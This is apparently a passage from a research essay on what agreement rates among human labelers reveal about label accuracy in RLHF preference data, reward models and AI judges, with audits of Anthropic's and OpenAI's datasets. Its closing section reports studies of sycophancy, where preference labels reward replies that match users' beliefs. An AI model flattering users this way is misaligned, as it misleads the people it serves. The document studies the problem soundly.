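Now suppose that an answer key exists and that each comparison has exactly one correct option. Two people who choose differently can't both be right. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and d is the rate at which they disagree, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

With two options, the exact relation between two people's error rates, e₁ and e₂, is e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b, where d is the share of comparisons on which they disagree and b is the share that both get wrong. The formula holds because each disagreement contains one error and each shared mistake contains two. We can't calculate b from the agreement rate alone.

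Anthropic's researchers and labelers disagreed on 37% of comparisons, so their error rates add up to at least 37 percentage points. If either group made no mistakes, the other was right on 63% of the comparisons. If both groups were wrong equally often, each was wrong at least 18.5% of the time. However the errors were divided, the average accuracy of the two groups on that sample was at most 81.5%.

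The inequality also applies to researchers. In the 2020 summarization work, they disagreed with each other on 27% of the headline comparisons, so their average error rate was at least 13.5% against any fixed answer key, including one based on their own considered judgment. On TL;DR in 2019, two people could disagree and both be wrong, but the same reasoning still gives an average error of at least 19.5% for the researchers and 27% for the labelers.

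*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) proposes that scientists who build answer keys from the opinions of disagreeing experts should always publish what the disagreements imply about the experts' competence. Its example is MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark whose human experts agree about 80% of the time. The inequality above implies that those experts would be wrong on at least 10% of the questions on average. The paper also warns that such logic can't establish whether a correct key exists.

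### Why agreement caps accuracy but sets no floor

A further assumption gives a tighter limit for two people from the same group. For each comparison, let p be the probability that a labeler drawn at random from the group picks the correct option. Assume that two labelers drawn this way choose independently on a given comparison, each with the same p. The probability p can vary between comparisons. It might be 0.95 for an easy pair and 0.1 for a pair in which the wrong answer looks impressive, so labelers can share a bias without violating the assumption.

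Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². It helps to write m = 2p − 1 for the group's lean toward the correct option. The lean is 1 if everyone picks the correct option, 0 if they are evenly split and −1 if everyone picks the wrong one. In these terms,

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + m²/2

The left side, averaged over all comparisons, is the agreement rate a, so the mean of m² is 2a − 1, which is also kappa for two options. Mean accuracy is the mean of p, which equals (1 + the mean of m)/2.

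Jensen's inequality implies that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The mean of m must then lie between −√(2a − 1) and √(2a − 1), and so

(1 − √(2a − 1))/2 ≤ mean accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

For InstructGPT's training labelers, a is 0.726, 2a − 1 is 0.452 and its square root is 0.672, so their accuracy could be anything from 16.4% to 83.6%.

The two limits mirror each other because the agreement rate doesn't depend on the answer key. If every entry in the key were reversed, the labelers' choices and their agreement rate would stay the same, but labels that were 83.6% accurate would become 16.4% accurate.

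Under these assumptions, higher agreement widens the range of possible accuracy. At 50% agreement, accuracy must be exactly 50%. At 90% agreement, it can range from 5.3% to 94.7%.

The table shows four imaginary datasets, each with an agreement rate of 72.6%. The last column gives the accuracy of an ideal reward model, one that always predicts the labelers' more popular choice.

| How labelers choose | Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of a majority of three | Ideal prediction of one label |
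|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6% pick the correct option on every comparison | 83.6% | 92.8% | 83.6% |
| All are correct on 45.2% of comparisons and guess on the rest | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| 83.6% are correct on half the comparisons and 83.6% are wrong on the other half | 50% | 50% | 83.6% |
| 83.6% pick the wrong option on every comparison | 16.4% | 7.2% | 83.6% |

The last dataset is an unlikely description of InstructGPT's data, but we can't rule it out from the agreement rate alone. We would need a further assumption, such as that most people can recognize a better answer. If labelers lean toward the correct option on every comparison, m is never negative, and mean accuracy can't fall below the agreement rate. InstructGPT's range then narrows to between 72.6% and 83.6%. The assumption is plausible when labelers need to spot an answer that ignores the question, but risky when they need to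 catch subtle factual errors.

More options can help if people's mistakes are spread out. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a study of agreement among AI answers, derives the condition for a single question. If the wrong answers are divided evenly among three alternatives, a leading answer with more than a third of the votes must be correct. If all the errors fall on one alternative, no share of the votes guarantees that the leading answer is correct. This problem always exists with two outputs, and it exists with four whenever most mistakes fall on one wrong option, as they might have done with a copied summary in 2019.

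*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses human labels to derive a lower bound on a model's accuracy against true answers that nobody has seen. The reversed answer key shows that any useful bound of this kind for choices between two options needs an assumption linking people's votes to the truth.

### Whether a reward model can beat the agreement rate

A model can match human labelers more often than they match each other. Many researchers have nonetheless treated human agreement as a ceiling, reasoning that if two people agree only 73% of the time, a model shouldn't be able to match either of them more often. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this belief in research papers, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors. An earlier review had identified 20 systems that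 exceeded the supposed ceiling.

A reward model can match labelers more often than they match each other. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer summary A to summary B. Two random labelers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, because both choices vary. A reward model that always predicts A matches a random labeler 80% of the time, because only the labeler's choice varies.

In general, the ideal reward model predicts a label on a given comparison with probability (1 + |m|)/2, where |m| is the strength of the labelers' lean in either direction. Since |m| is at most 1, it is never smaller than m², so its mean is at least 2a − 1. By Jensen's inequality, its mean is at most √(2a − 1). Therefore

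a ≤ ideal accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

An ideal model, one that always picks the response most labelers prefer, would agree with a labeler at least as often as two labelers agree with each other. The two rates would be equal only if labelers were either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison.

For InstructGPT's training labelers, the ideal accuracy is between 72.6% and 83.6%. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on, so they may have been anywhere from almost ideal to about 11 points short. This assumes that the agreement rate and the reward models' accuracy describe similar comparisons. It also assumes that the models had no information about which labeler made each choice, since using a person's habits could make higher accuracy possible.

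Richie and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. Two artificial annotators each labeled half of 1,000 training items and all of 100 test items, choosing at random with probabilities that depended on a single number. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.16, while a simple model trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35. The model's agreement with the annotators was still higher than their agreement with each other under many conditions when they had different thresholds or were less random. It could be lower when the annotators used information that the model didn't have. Agreement between annotators did predict how well the model would do, which may be why people mistake it for a limit.

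The *Safe RLHF* results show the same thing with real labelers. In the first round, the helpfulness model predicted 78.1% of test preferences, compared with 69.0% agreement between labelers. For harmlessness, the figures were 74.5% and 66.5%. If the rates describe similar pairs, the formula gives upper limits on model accuracy of 80.8% for helpfulness and 78.8% for harmlessness, so both models were above the agreement rates but below the limits.

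In the 2020 summarization work, the larger reward model also predicted labelers' choices slightly better than another labeler did on the headline comparisons, but it may still have had room to improve. It matched a labeler 70.8% of the time, while the majority vote of other labelers did so 74.4% of the time. An ideal model would do at least as well as any such vote, so if these rates are exact, the reward model fell at least 3.6 points short of ideal. Each rate has a margin of about two points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

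*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, describes agreement among its four experts as a bound on how well anyone can validate its AI judge. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.42, but the judge's kappa with the experts' majority was 0.54 on items where they had a majority.

### What three votes reveal

Majority votes provide information that a single agreement rate doesn't. In the table of imaginary datasets, taking three votes improves the labels if every labeler leans slightly toward the correct option, but not if labelers are certain on some comparisons and guess on the rest. When Stiennon and colleagues took three votes instead of one, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, which can help distinguish between these patterns.

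To see what equal, independent errors would predict, start with the 72% agreement between labelers in the training set. The formula gives each labeler an accuracy of 83.2%. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 92.5%

Single labelers also agreed with researchers 72% of the time, so under the model researchers have the same 83.2% accuracy. A researcher and the majority, which is 92.5% accurate, match when both are right or both are wrong. This happens in 0.832 × 0.925 + 0.168 × 0.075, or about 78%, of cases. If the comparisons were instead a mixture of clear cases and coin flips, agreement would have stayed at 72%.

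The observed 77% is much closer to the prediction from equal errors. This suggests that labelers who disagreed were often not guessing, and that on many comparisons most of the group favored one answer while a minority chose the other. The paper gives no margins of error for the 72% and 77% on this subset, so the difference between 77% and 78% is not meaningful. The headline sample also fits equal errors, which would lead a labeler to match the majority of three others 74.4% of the time, the same as the observed rate.

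If the researchers' labels were all correct and each labeler independently had a 72% chance of matching them on every comparison, two labelers would agree with each other only about 60% of the time. The observed rate was 72%, so either the researchers' labels contained errors, or labelers found the same comparisons hard or shared preferences that the researchers didn't have.

### The same equations without an answer key

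None of these calculations depends on which output is really better. Let p be the probability that a labeler picks the option this group tends to prefer, rather than the correct one. Two labelers still agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², a majority of three still makes the group's usual choice with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), and the ideal reward model still predicts the more popular option. The only change is that p can no longer be below one half, because the group's preferred option is by definition the one most labelers choose. For InstructGPT, this means a typical training labeler sided with the group on between 72.6% and 83.6% of comparisons.

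OpenAI's 2019 results show why the distinction matters. When Ziegler and colleagues took the majority of three votes, the labelers' preference for copied summaries looked even stronger, but the researchers thought that preference was wrong.

The rise from 72% to 77% in 2020 is more encouraging, because it shows that the labelers' common tendency matched the researchers' judgment better than individual labels did. But OpenAI had trained the labelers to share that judgment, so the rise doesn't show that the judgment was right.

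Some of the minority choices may not be errors at all. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects to the usual practice of treating variation between annotators as noise, because people can differ for good reasons and a question can have several plausible answers. If 80% of users want a short reply and 20% want a long one, a majority of three labelers drawn from those users will choose the short reply about 90% of the time. The majority vote therefore matches the group's main preference more often than a single labeler would, but it hides the minority who wanted something else.

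An independent score doesn't automatically show which labels are correct either. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts chose between material structures that a computer had also scored. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed with each other less often than they would have if each expert had departed from the score independently. Comparisons that are hard for everyone can produce this pattern, but most pairs still disagreed less than expected when the researchers compared experts only on items of similar measured difficulty. On six comparisons, at least 80% of the experts' votes went against the score. The researchers interpret these votes as reflecting a criterion that the experts shared and the score lacked. Anyone using the score as the answer key would have counted them as errors.

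## How later papers used the figures

Later researchers mostly used agreement rates in four ways: as a sign of good data, as a measure of noise, as a ceiling for reward models, and as the bar an AI judge must reach before it can replace people. Some cited the early RLHF figures, while others measured agreement on their own data and reasoned about it in the same way. They seldom wrote that an agreement rate proved the labels correct. When they implied that labels were correct, they usually did so by calling the reply a labeler had chosen the "ground truth" or by describing a match with a person's choice as "accuracy."

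### A mark of good data

In discussing researcher-labeler agreement, Kaufmann and colleagues say that high-quality labels matter for the final policy, and they attribute the 77% agreement in OpenAI's 2020 summarization work to closer contact with labelers. But they don't treat agreement as proof of correctness. "Perfect labels are often impossible," they write, because the tasks are subjective, and they cite the 73% agreement between researchers as an example. They also warn that people's feedback is biased toward whatever is easy to judge, citing a 2024 study in which people favored assertive answers over factual ones.

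Researchers also use agreement to check the quality of AI labels. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method of generating preference data with language models, compared human and AI labels on 300 samples. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time and with the AI labelers up to 90%. The paper concluded that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences, which is a narrower claim than that the preferred answers are correct.

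*2D-DPO* (2024) comes closest to equating agreement with correctness. Five people reviewed each of 500 labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers counted a label as correct unless more than two reviewers objected. By this measure, GPT-4's accuracy was above 80% on every aspect of quality and 99.4% on safety. However, reviewers may accept an existing label that they would not have chosen themselves.

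### A measure of noise

Researchers who want to improve reward models tend to treat the same kind of figure as a sign of a problem. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that a group of trained in-house experts and a group of outside annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs of responses. They could prefer either response or call the two equal. The paper describes the disagreement as an obstacle to training reward models.

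But the groups preferred opposite responses on only 4.5% of the pairs. In most mismatches, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. When the researchers set aside some of the ties, the groups agreed on 77% of the remaining pairs and chose opposite responses on 6.5%, so one group must have declared a tie on the other 16.5%. If the researchers had dropped every tie, as Stiennon and colleagues did, the same judgments would have produced an unusually high agreement rate of about 92% (77 / 83.5).

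*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the success of AI feedback to AI labelers being more consistent, which removes the noise and disagreement of crowdsourced data. Consistency alone is a weak explanation, because a labeler who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent.

Calling disagreement "noise" also implies that it has no meaning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this assumption by sorting disagreements in human preference data into ten kinds. Most came from underspecified requests or differences in response style. For example, if a prompt asks for a story without specifying a length, one labeler may want a short one and another a long one. Collecting more labels would give a better estimate of how many people prefer each length, but it wouldn't show which one the user wanted.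 *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead treats low agreement as a sign of a difficult comparison, and questions whether researchers should try to maximize agreement.

### A ceiling for reward models

Researchers use human agreement as an upper limit on reward model accuracy, although a model can match labelers more often than they match each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 comparisons between AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers called a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Their own model scored 65.7%. They concluded that it had closed most of the gap to that bound and that its remaining errors came largely from ambiguous samples.

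The agreement rate doesn't support that conclusion. If experts judge independently, an ideal model could predict one expert's choice up to 82.7% of the time, and the majority choice of three experts even more often. The researchers' model may therefore have been about 6 points short of ideal, or 17 points or more.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, treats the ceiling more carefully. Five raters judged each pair, and on average 74.1% of them sided with the majority. The researchers note that a model scoring above this level is choosing more decisively on pairs where an average rater would be unsure. But they also consider any accuracy above 78% suspect, probably a sign of leaked test data or a faulty answer key.

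A model can reach high accuracy legitimately. Suppose 80% of designers would choose design A on every pair. The majority of a panel of five would then choose A about 94% of the time, and a model that always predicted A would match the majority just as often. *TASTE* includes a second estimate of the ceiling that assumes nobody can predict which way a 3–2 vote will go. That assumption is plausible when a pair divides designers evenly, but some 3–2 votes will occur by chance even when designers as a group clearly prefer one design.

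### The bar for AI judges

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, so researchers want to know how much label quality they lose by using them. A common argument is that people disagree among themselves, so an AI that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can replace a human labeler.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used this argument for summaries. They had PaLM 2, Google's language model, label comparisons from the 2020 OpenAI dataset, and its labels matched the human ones 78% of the time. They compared this with a human agreement rate of 73–77% and judged that the AI did well "in absolute terms."

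Two differences between the AI and human figures bias the comparison in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues kept only summary comparisons on which the labeler had expressed high confidence, while the human rates included uncertain ones, which makes the AI look better. Using the 73–77% range makes the AI look worse. That range combines agreement between researchers with agreement between labelers and researchers, but PaLM 2 was predicting labelers' choices, so the closer match is the 72% agreement between two labelers in the training set. It is unclear which effect is larger.

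Lee and colleagues had better evidence from the finished models. People preferred summaries from the AI-trained policy and the human-trained policy equally often. They also preferred a third policy's summaries to the starting model's in 68% of comparisons, even though that policy learned from a much smaller AI labeler that matched people only 62.7% of the time. An AI labeler can therefore fall well below the human agreement rate and still be useful for training.

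*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of training directly on comparisons, used GPT-4 to evaluate summaries. To justify this, the researchers asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, to judge some of the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other, and the researchers called it a "reasonable proxy" for human evaluation.

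For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, researchers tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. They then compared a pool of 13 simulated annotators with the majority vote of three of these workers. The simulated pool matched the majority 65% of the time, and another person matched it 66% of the time.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made a similar comparison with 58 expert-level labelers. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. With ties removed, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other.

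| Paper | Comparisons | AI and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries, high-confidence labels only for the AI | 78% | 73–77%, from the 2020 paper |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | Summaries from two strong models | 67–70% | 65% |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | Summaries from one model at low and high randomness | 85–86% | 87% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | Answers to instructions, against a majority of three | 65% | 66% |
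| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | First answers to questions, ties removed | 85% | 81% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | First answers to questions, ties included | 66% | 63% |

The human agreement rate used to evaluate a judge depends heavily on which summaries are compared. The same group of volunteers agreed 65% of the time when the summaries came from two strong models. They agreed 87% of the time when both summaries came from one model, with one written at a setting that makes word choice more random, which usually made that summary worse. A judge that scored 75% would beat the first rate but fall well below the second.

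### Judges that reach the bar and still mislead

An agreement rate shows how often a judge makes mistakes, but not whether those mistakes favor one side. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested two prompts for GPT-4. One asked which summary was better, and the other also asked which was more concise. On pairs from strong models, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the concise one (67%), but the simple prompt led it to favor long, repetitive summaries. People preferred the new method's summaries to the reference model's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time with the simple prompt, which would have reversed the ranking, and 54% with the concise prompt, which the paper used for its main results.

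*AlpacaFarm* found another problem in training. With human feedback, raising the reward score improved the models at first and then made them worse. Its pool of simulated annotators reproduced this pattern once the pool was made inconsistent, partly by reversing a quarter of its labels at random. A single GPT-4 annotator agreed with people more often than this noisy pool did, but models trained on its labels showed no decline. A developer relying on the GPT-4 annotator would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer.

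A judge can also do well on average while failing on questions that have a right answer. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a math question in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. Showing it a reference solution reduced the failures to 3, and current models are far better at mathematics. The overall 85% agreement rate did not reveal the problem. When discussing a way to make GPT-4's verdicts more consistent, the paper cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy."

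*Direct Preference Optimization* includes an example in which a person and an AI judge both favored a wrong answer. In Anthropic's dataset, someone asks for the sum of 7 and 2, and the preferred reply is "11." The paper labels this reply "GT," for ground truth, though it is wrong. When GPT-4 compared it with a rambling reply that gave the correct sum, it chose "11" and called it accurate, a mistake the paper acknowledges in the caption. The original labeler had compared "11" with a different reply, so they may have been choosing between two bad answers.

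### The same test in newer evaluations

Researchers have continued to use human agreement as the standard for AI annotators, even when it is very low. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reported that people choosing between pairs of texts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17. GPT-4 agreed with them at 0.22, and the paper called it a "reasonable surrogate" for human annotators. If people chose the two options about equally often, those kappas correspond to agreement rates of about 59% and 61%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

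*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, compared its AI judge against a higher rate of human agreement. People agreed with each other on 88.9% of yes-or-no judgments and with the AI judge on 86.7%. But each pair of annotators shared only 30 items, and the pairs' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, so a different choice of annotators could easily have changed the human agreement rate.

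*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about the limits of human labels. The benchmark measures whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions. The researchers write that crowdworkers are "not a source of ground truth" on this, but still compare their AI judge, OpenAI's o3, with 468 of them. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that also works for numerical scores. The judge's alpha with the average human score was 0.58, while a single worker's alpha with the average of the others was 0.32. They took this as support for the judge's quality relative to crowdworkers.

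That is a reasonable reading, but averaging removes much of the randomness in individual scores, so a consistent judge has an advantage over any single worker. The result shows that o3 was closer to the crowd's average than a typical worker was, but not that the average was right. The researchers also read a sample of the disagreements and tended to side with o3, so the final standard was their judgment.

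### Errors in transmission

As researchers repeated the early figures, they sometimes changed which people the figures described. The table compares three later accounts with the originals.

| Later account | Reported figure | Original measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 38% and 46% between researchers and labelers in 2019 | The 2019 text agrees, but its appendix table gives these rates for pairs of labelers |
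| Lee and colleagues | 73–77% agreement between human annotators in 2020 | 73% between researchers, 77% between labelers and researchers |
| Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 76% among OpenAI's labelers | 72.6% among InstructGPT's training labelers, 77.3% among held-out labelers |
| Lodoen and Orchard | 63% among Anthropic's labelers | About 63% between labelers and researchers |

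Kaufmann and colleagues copied the text of Ziegler and colleagues accurately, so the mistake probably began in the original. It affects the survey's account, in which closer work with labelers raised their agreement with researchers. If the appendix table is right, agreement on Reddit summaries rose from 38% in 2019, not 46%, so the improvement was larger than the survey suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues note that labelers chose among four options in 2019 but not that they chose between two in 2020, which accounts for part of the rise.

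Kaufmann and colleagues report the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers and mention that OpenAI had screened them for agreement with researchers. They omit the 77.3% agreement among labelers who had not taken the screening test, so a reader could easily credit the screening for the 72.6%.

Lodoen and Orchard's account differs more from the originals. Citing the InstructGPT paper, they write that OpenAI selected labelers who agreed with each other 76% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues selected labelers partly by their agreement with the researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75%. They measured agreement between labelers separately and published two rates, neither of which is 76%. Lodoen and Orchard then describe Anthropic's 63% as lower agreement among its own labelers, which suggests that OpenAI's labelers were 13 points more consistent. The published data can't support that comparison,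 because Anthropic never reported how often two of its labelers agreed.

### Whose judgment the labels represent

Whether agreement is a suitable check depends on which of Coyne's three roles the labelers have: extension, evidence or authority.

Coyne finds the extension role in all three OpenAI papers. In this role, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Ziegler and colleagues gave the labeling company about 100 of their own example comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their preferences as researchers. Comparing labels with the researchers' choices is the natural check for this role, and agreement between labelers is also useful.

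Labelers in the evidence role tell the designers something they don't already know. Coyne puts the labelers in Anthropic's 2022 paper in this role, along with those in a 2022 DeepMind paper, who judged whether replies broke specific rules, such as a ban on giving financial advice. Agreement between labelers is a sensible check on evidence about facts, but Coyne advises against using either agreement or the designers' own labels to check evidence about what a community prefers.

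In the authority role, labels carry weight because of who the labelers are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" drawn from the population, with some right to settle a question that has no correct answer. Removing labelers for disagreeing with the designers would therefore defeat the purpose. His examples include "jury learning," a 2022 proposal that requires developers to choose which groups' judgments decide a system's output.

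By this scheme, Anthropic and OpenAI both published the less suitable agreement rate. Anthropic's 63% measures agreement between labelers and researchers, although the researchers had deliberately left the standard to the labelers. Agreement between labelers would have been more informative if the labelers were providing evidence about facts. OpenAI wanted the InstructGPT labelers to follow the researchers' judgment, but published only how often the labelers agreed with each other.

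The roles overlap in practice. InstructGPT's labelers also had to infer what each customer wanted, so their labels were partly evidence of other people's preferences. Coyne points to similar overlaps, such as Anthropic's Slack discussions of hard cases, which brought the researchers' views into supposedly independent judgments. He suggests that unclear roles may partly explain low agreement. Two careful labelers told to choose "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs might choose differently simply because one applied company policy and the other applied personal judgment or community standards.

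### When there is no answer key

The best defense of using agreement is that researchers often have nothing better. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle both images and text, used existing answer keys where they were available. For long, free-form responses that had no key, it used judgments from three people per example.

Agreement was low at first, so the researchers improved the instructions. The share of responses on which all three people agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and agreement on comparisons between responses rose by a similar amount. Without these rates, they would have had little warning that people were interpreting the task differently. A rate near chance would also have been a good reason not to train on individual labels, even if no one knew which ones were right.

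High agreement is harder to interpret, because clearer instructions can also lead all the labelers to make the same mistake. But researchers can usually check part of a dataset without relying on agreement, such as the sums, dates and web links that appear alongside requests for stories and advice in conversations with an AI assistant.

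## What later checks of the same data found about the labels

Anthropic published its comparisons, so other researchers could relabel some of them, look for mistakes and test which qualities the labelers preferred. Most of these checks compared the labels with the judgments of other people or an AI model, so they measured agreement again, as did the relabeling of OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons by Google's PaLM 2, described earlier. A few studies had something closer to known correct answers, and they found errors that people judging without help often missed.

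### Labeling the same conversations again

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness task and half from red-teaming. Thirty-three students in a graduate computer science course labeled them, with two students assigned to each comparison. The students chose the better reply or "none," and at a different time they rated each reply on its own, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

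When choosing between replies, two students gave the same answer on 59% of comparisons, counting "none" as an answer. They preferred opposite replies on 19%, and on the other 22% only one of them had a preference. Since "none" made up 20% of all answers, both students must have chosen it on about 9% of comparisons. When neither chose "none", they agreed about 72% of the time, almost the same rate as InstructGPT's training labelers.

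Anthropic never published an agreement rate for pairs of labelers, so this is a useful stand-in. If the students had been forced to choose, and had guessed whenever they had no preference, they would have agreed on about 66% of comparisons, only slightly more than Anthropic's 63%. Anthropic's low figure may therefore reflect close comparisons more than careless labelers, although the students were different people with different instructions.

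In one example, a user wants to steal a car and doesn't care that it's illegal. One reply suggests Uber or Lyft, and the other explains that the law exists for a reason. Two students could easily disagree about which reply is better without either making a mistake.

The students also contradicted themselves on 12% of comparisons, rating one reply higher but choosing the other when asked to pick between them directly. Some of this comes from the change of format, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure how often people repeat a choice. The comparisons that caused the sharpest disagreement in one format overlapped by only about a quarter with those in the other. Researchers who remove "ambiguous" comparisons after one round of labeling could therefore remove a largely different set if they changed the task.

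Dsouza and Kovatchev did not compare the students' choices with Anthropic's original labels. Their study shows how reproducible such labels are, but not how many of the originals were wrong.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an answer a person wouldn't repeat may not express a preference. They tested this on two datasets, neither from OpenAI or Anthropic. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harm on a scale of 0 to 100. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0.

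The paper's best-known result is that removing the less consistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure may also include changes from removing the more consistent raters. The researchers split the raters at the median for consistency, repeatedly drew five from each half, and classified each prompt as harmful or not by majority, with a cutoff score of 50. In an appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the combined 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of the judgments.

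The measure of consistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme are not all equally harmful, so a rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones can look less consistent than one who scores them all 90. Using a random half of the raters would probably have reversed some close judgments too, and the paper doesn't report how many.

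The 18.6% can't be applied to the OpenAI or Anthropic labels. Scores can drift without affecting comparisons, since a person who gives two replies 20 and 40 one day and 60 and 80 the next still prefers the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their datasets because more widely used ones rarely contain repeated judgments by the same person. Their test also compares people's judgments only with their own, so it can't detect a labeler who is consistently wrong. The general warning still applies, because a verdict on a contested case can depend on who judges it, and most of the early RLHF comparisons had only one judge.

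### Estimates of how many labels are wrong

To find mislabeled comparisons in Anthropic's data, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on it, shuffling the order each time. They then averaged the models' scores for the chosen and rejected replies. In about 25% of the training comparisons, the rejected reply scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label. In one case, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeler chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

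The models' disagreement with a quarter of the labels doesn't show that those labels are wrong. A reward model that predicts three quarters of the labels must disagree with the rest, and Anthropic's own largest model predicted only about 72% of the helpfulness labels. Even an ideal model would disagree with the label whenever a labeler honestly preferred the less popular reply. Using ten models doesn't solve this problem, because they were all trained on the same labels.

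The researchers also had GPT-4 label the validation set, which the reward models had not trained on. They sorted these comparisons by how much higher the ten models scored the chosen reply than the rejected one, and looked at groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the group where the scores most favored the chosen reply, 54.4% of a group where the scores were nearly equal, and 16.4% of the group where they most favored the rejected reply. The nearly equal cases included a request for help with a running routine, where one reply asked what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asked what kind of program they wanted.

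GPT-4's judgments are good evidence that the lowest group contains many poor labels. However, GPT-4 is itself a model, so this check still measures only agreement, and GPT-4 and the reward models could both favor long, thorough answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev found such a pattern among smaller models. When they inferred preferences from the probability each model assigned to the replies, pairs of models agreed with each other at kappas of 0.75 or more, but the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

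The auditors behind *Beyond the Safety Bundle* applied a standard of their own. They read a random sample of about 4,200 replies that Anthropic's red-teaming data marks as the less harmful of a pair, with one auditor judging each:

- They considered 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the reply refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- Another 44.5% were unhelpful. They avoided harm only because the model failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense.
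- The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

These percentages don't measure label accuracy, because a labeler can correctly identify the worse of two bad replies and the chosen reply will still be bad. The auditors accepted the labelers' understanding of harm and did not judge the comparisons again. Their finding matters most when developers treat the chosen replies as good examples. One common way of training with direct preference optimization, which the auditors also used, first teaches the model to imitate those replies.

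### Flattery and factual errors

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what labelers preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 comparisons using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. From these descriptions, a statistical model correctly predicted the labels for 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about the same accuracy as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model.

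No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Replies that GPT-4 judged more truthful were also more likely to be preferred, but relying on GPT-4's judgment means this result doesn't independently test factual accuracy. These are also general tendencies, so they can't be used to prove that any particular label is wrong.

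Agreeing with the user is also often the right thing to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the question with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and applies it to Anthropic's data and two other datasets. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the case that the labels teach flattery in general. The labelers in Anthropic's data were also the users, so those who rewarded agreement were favoring replies that agreed with their own claims.

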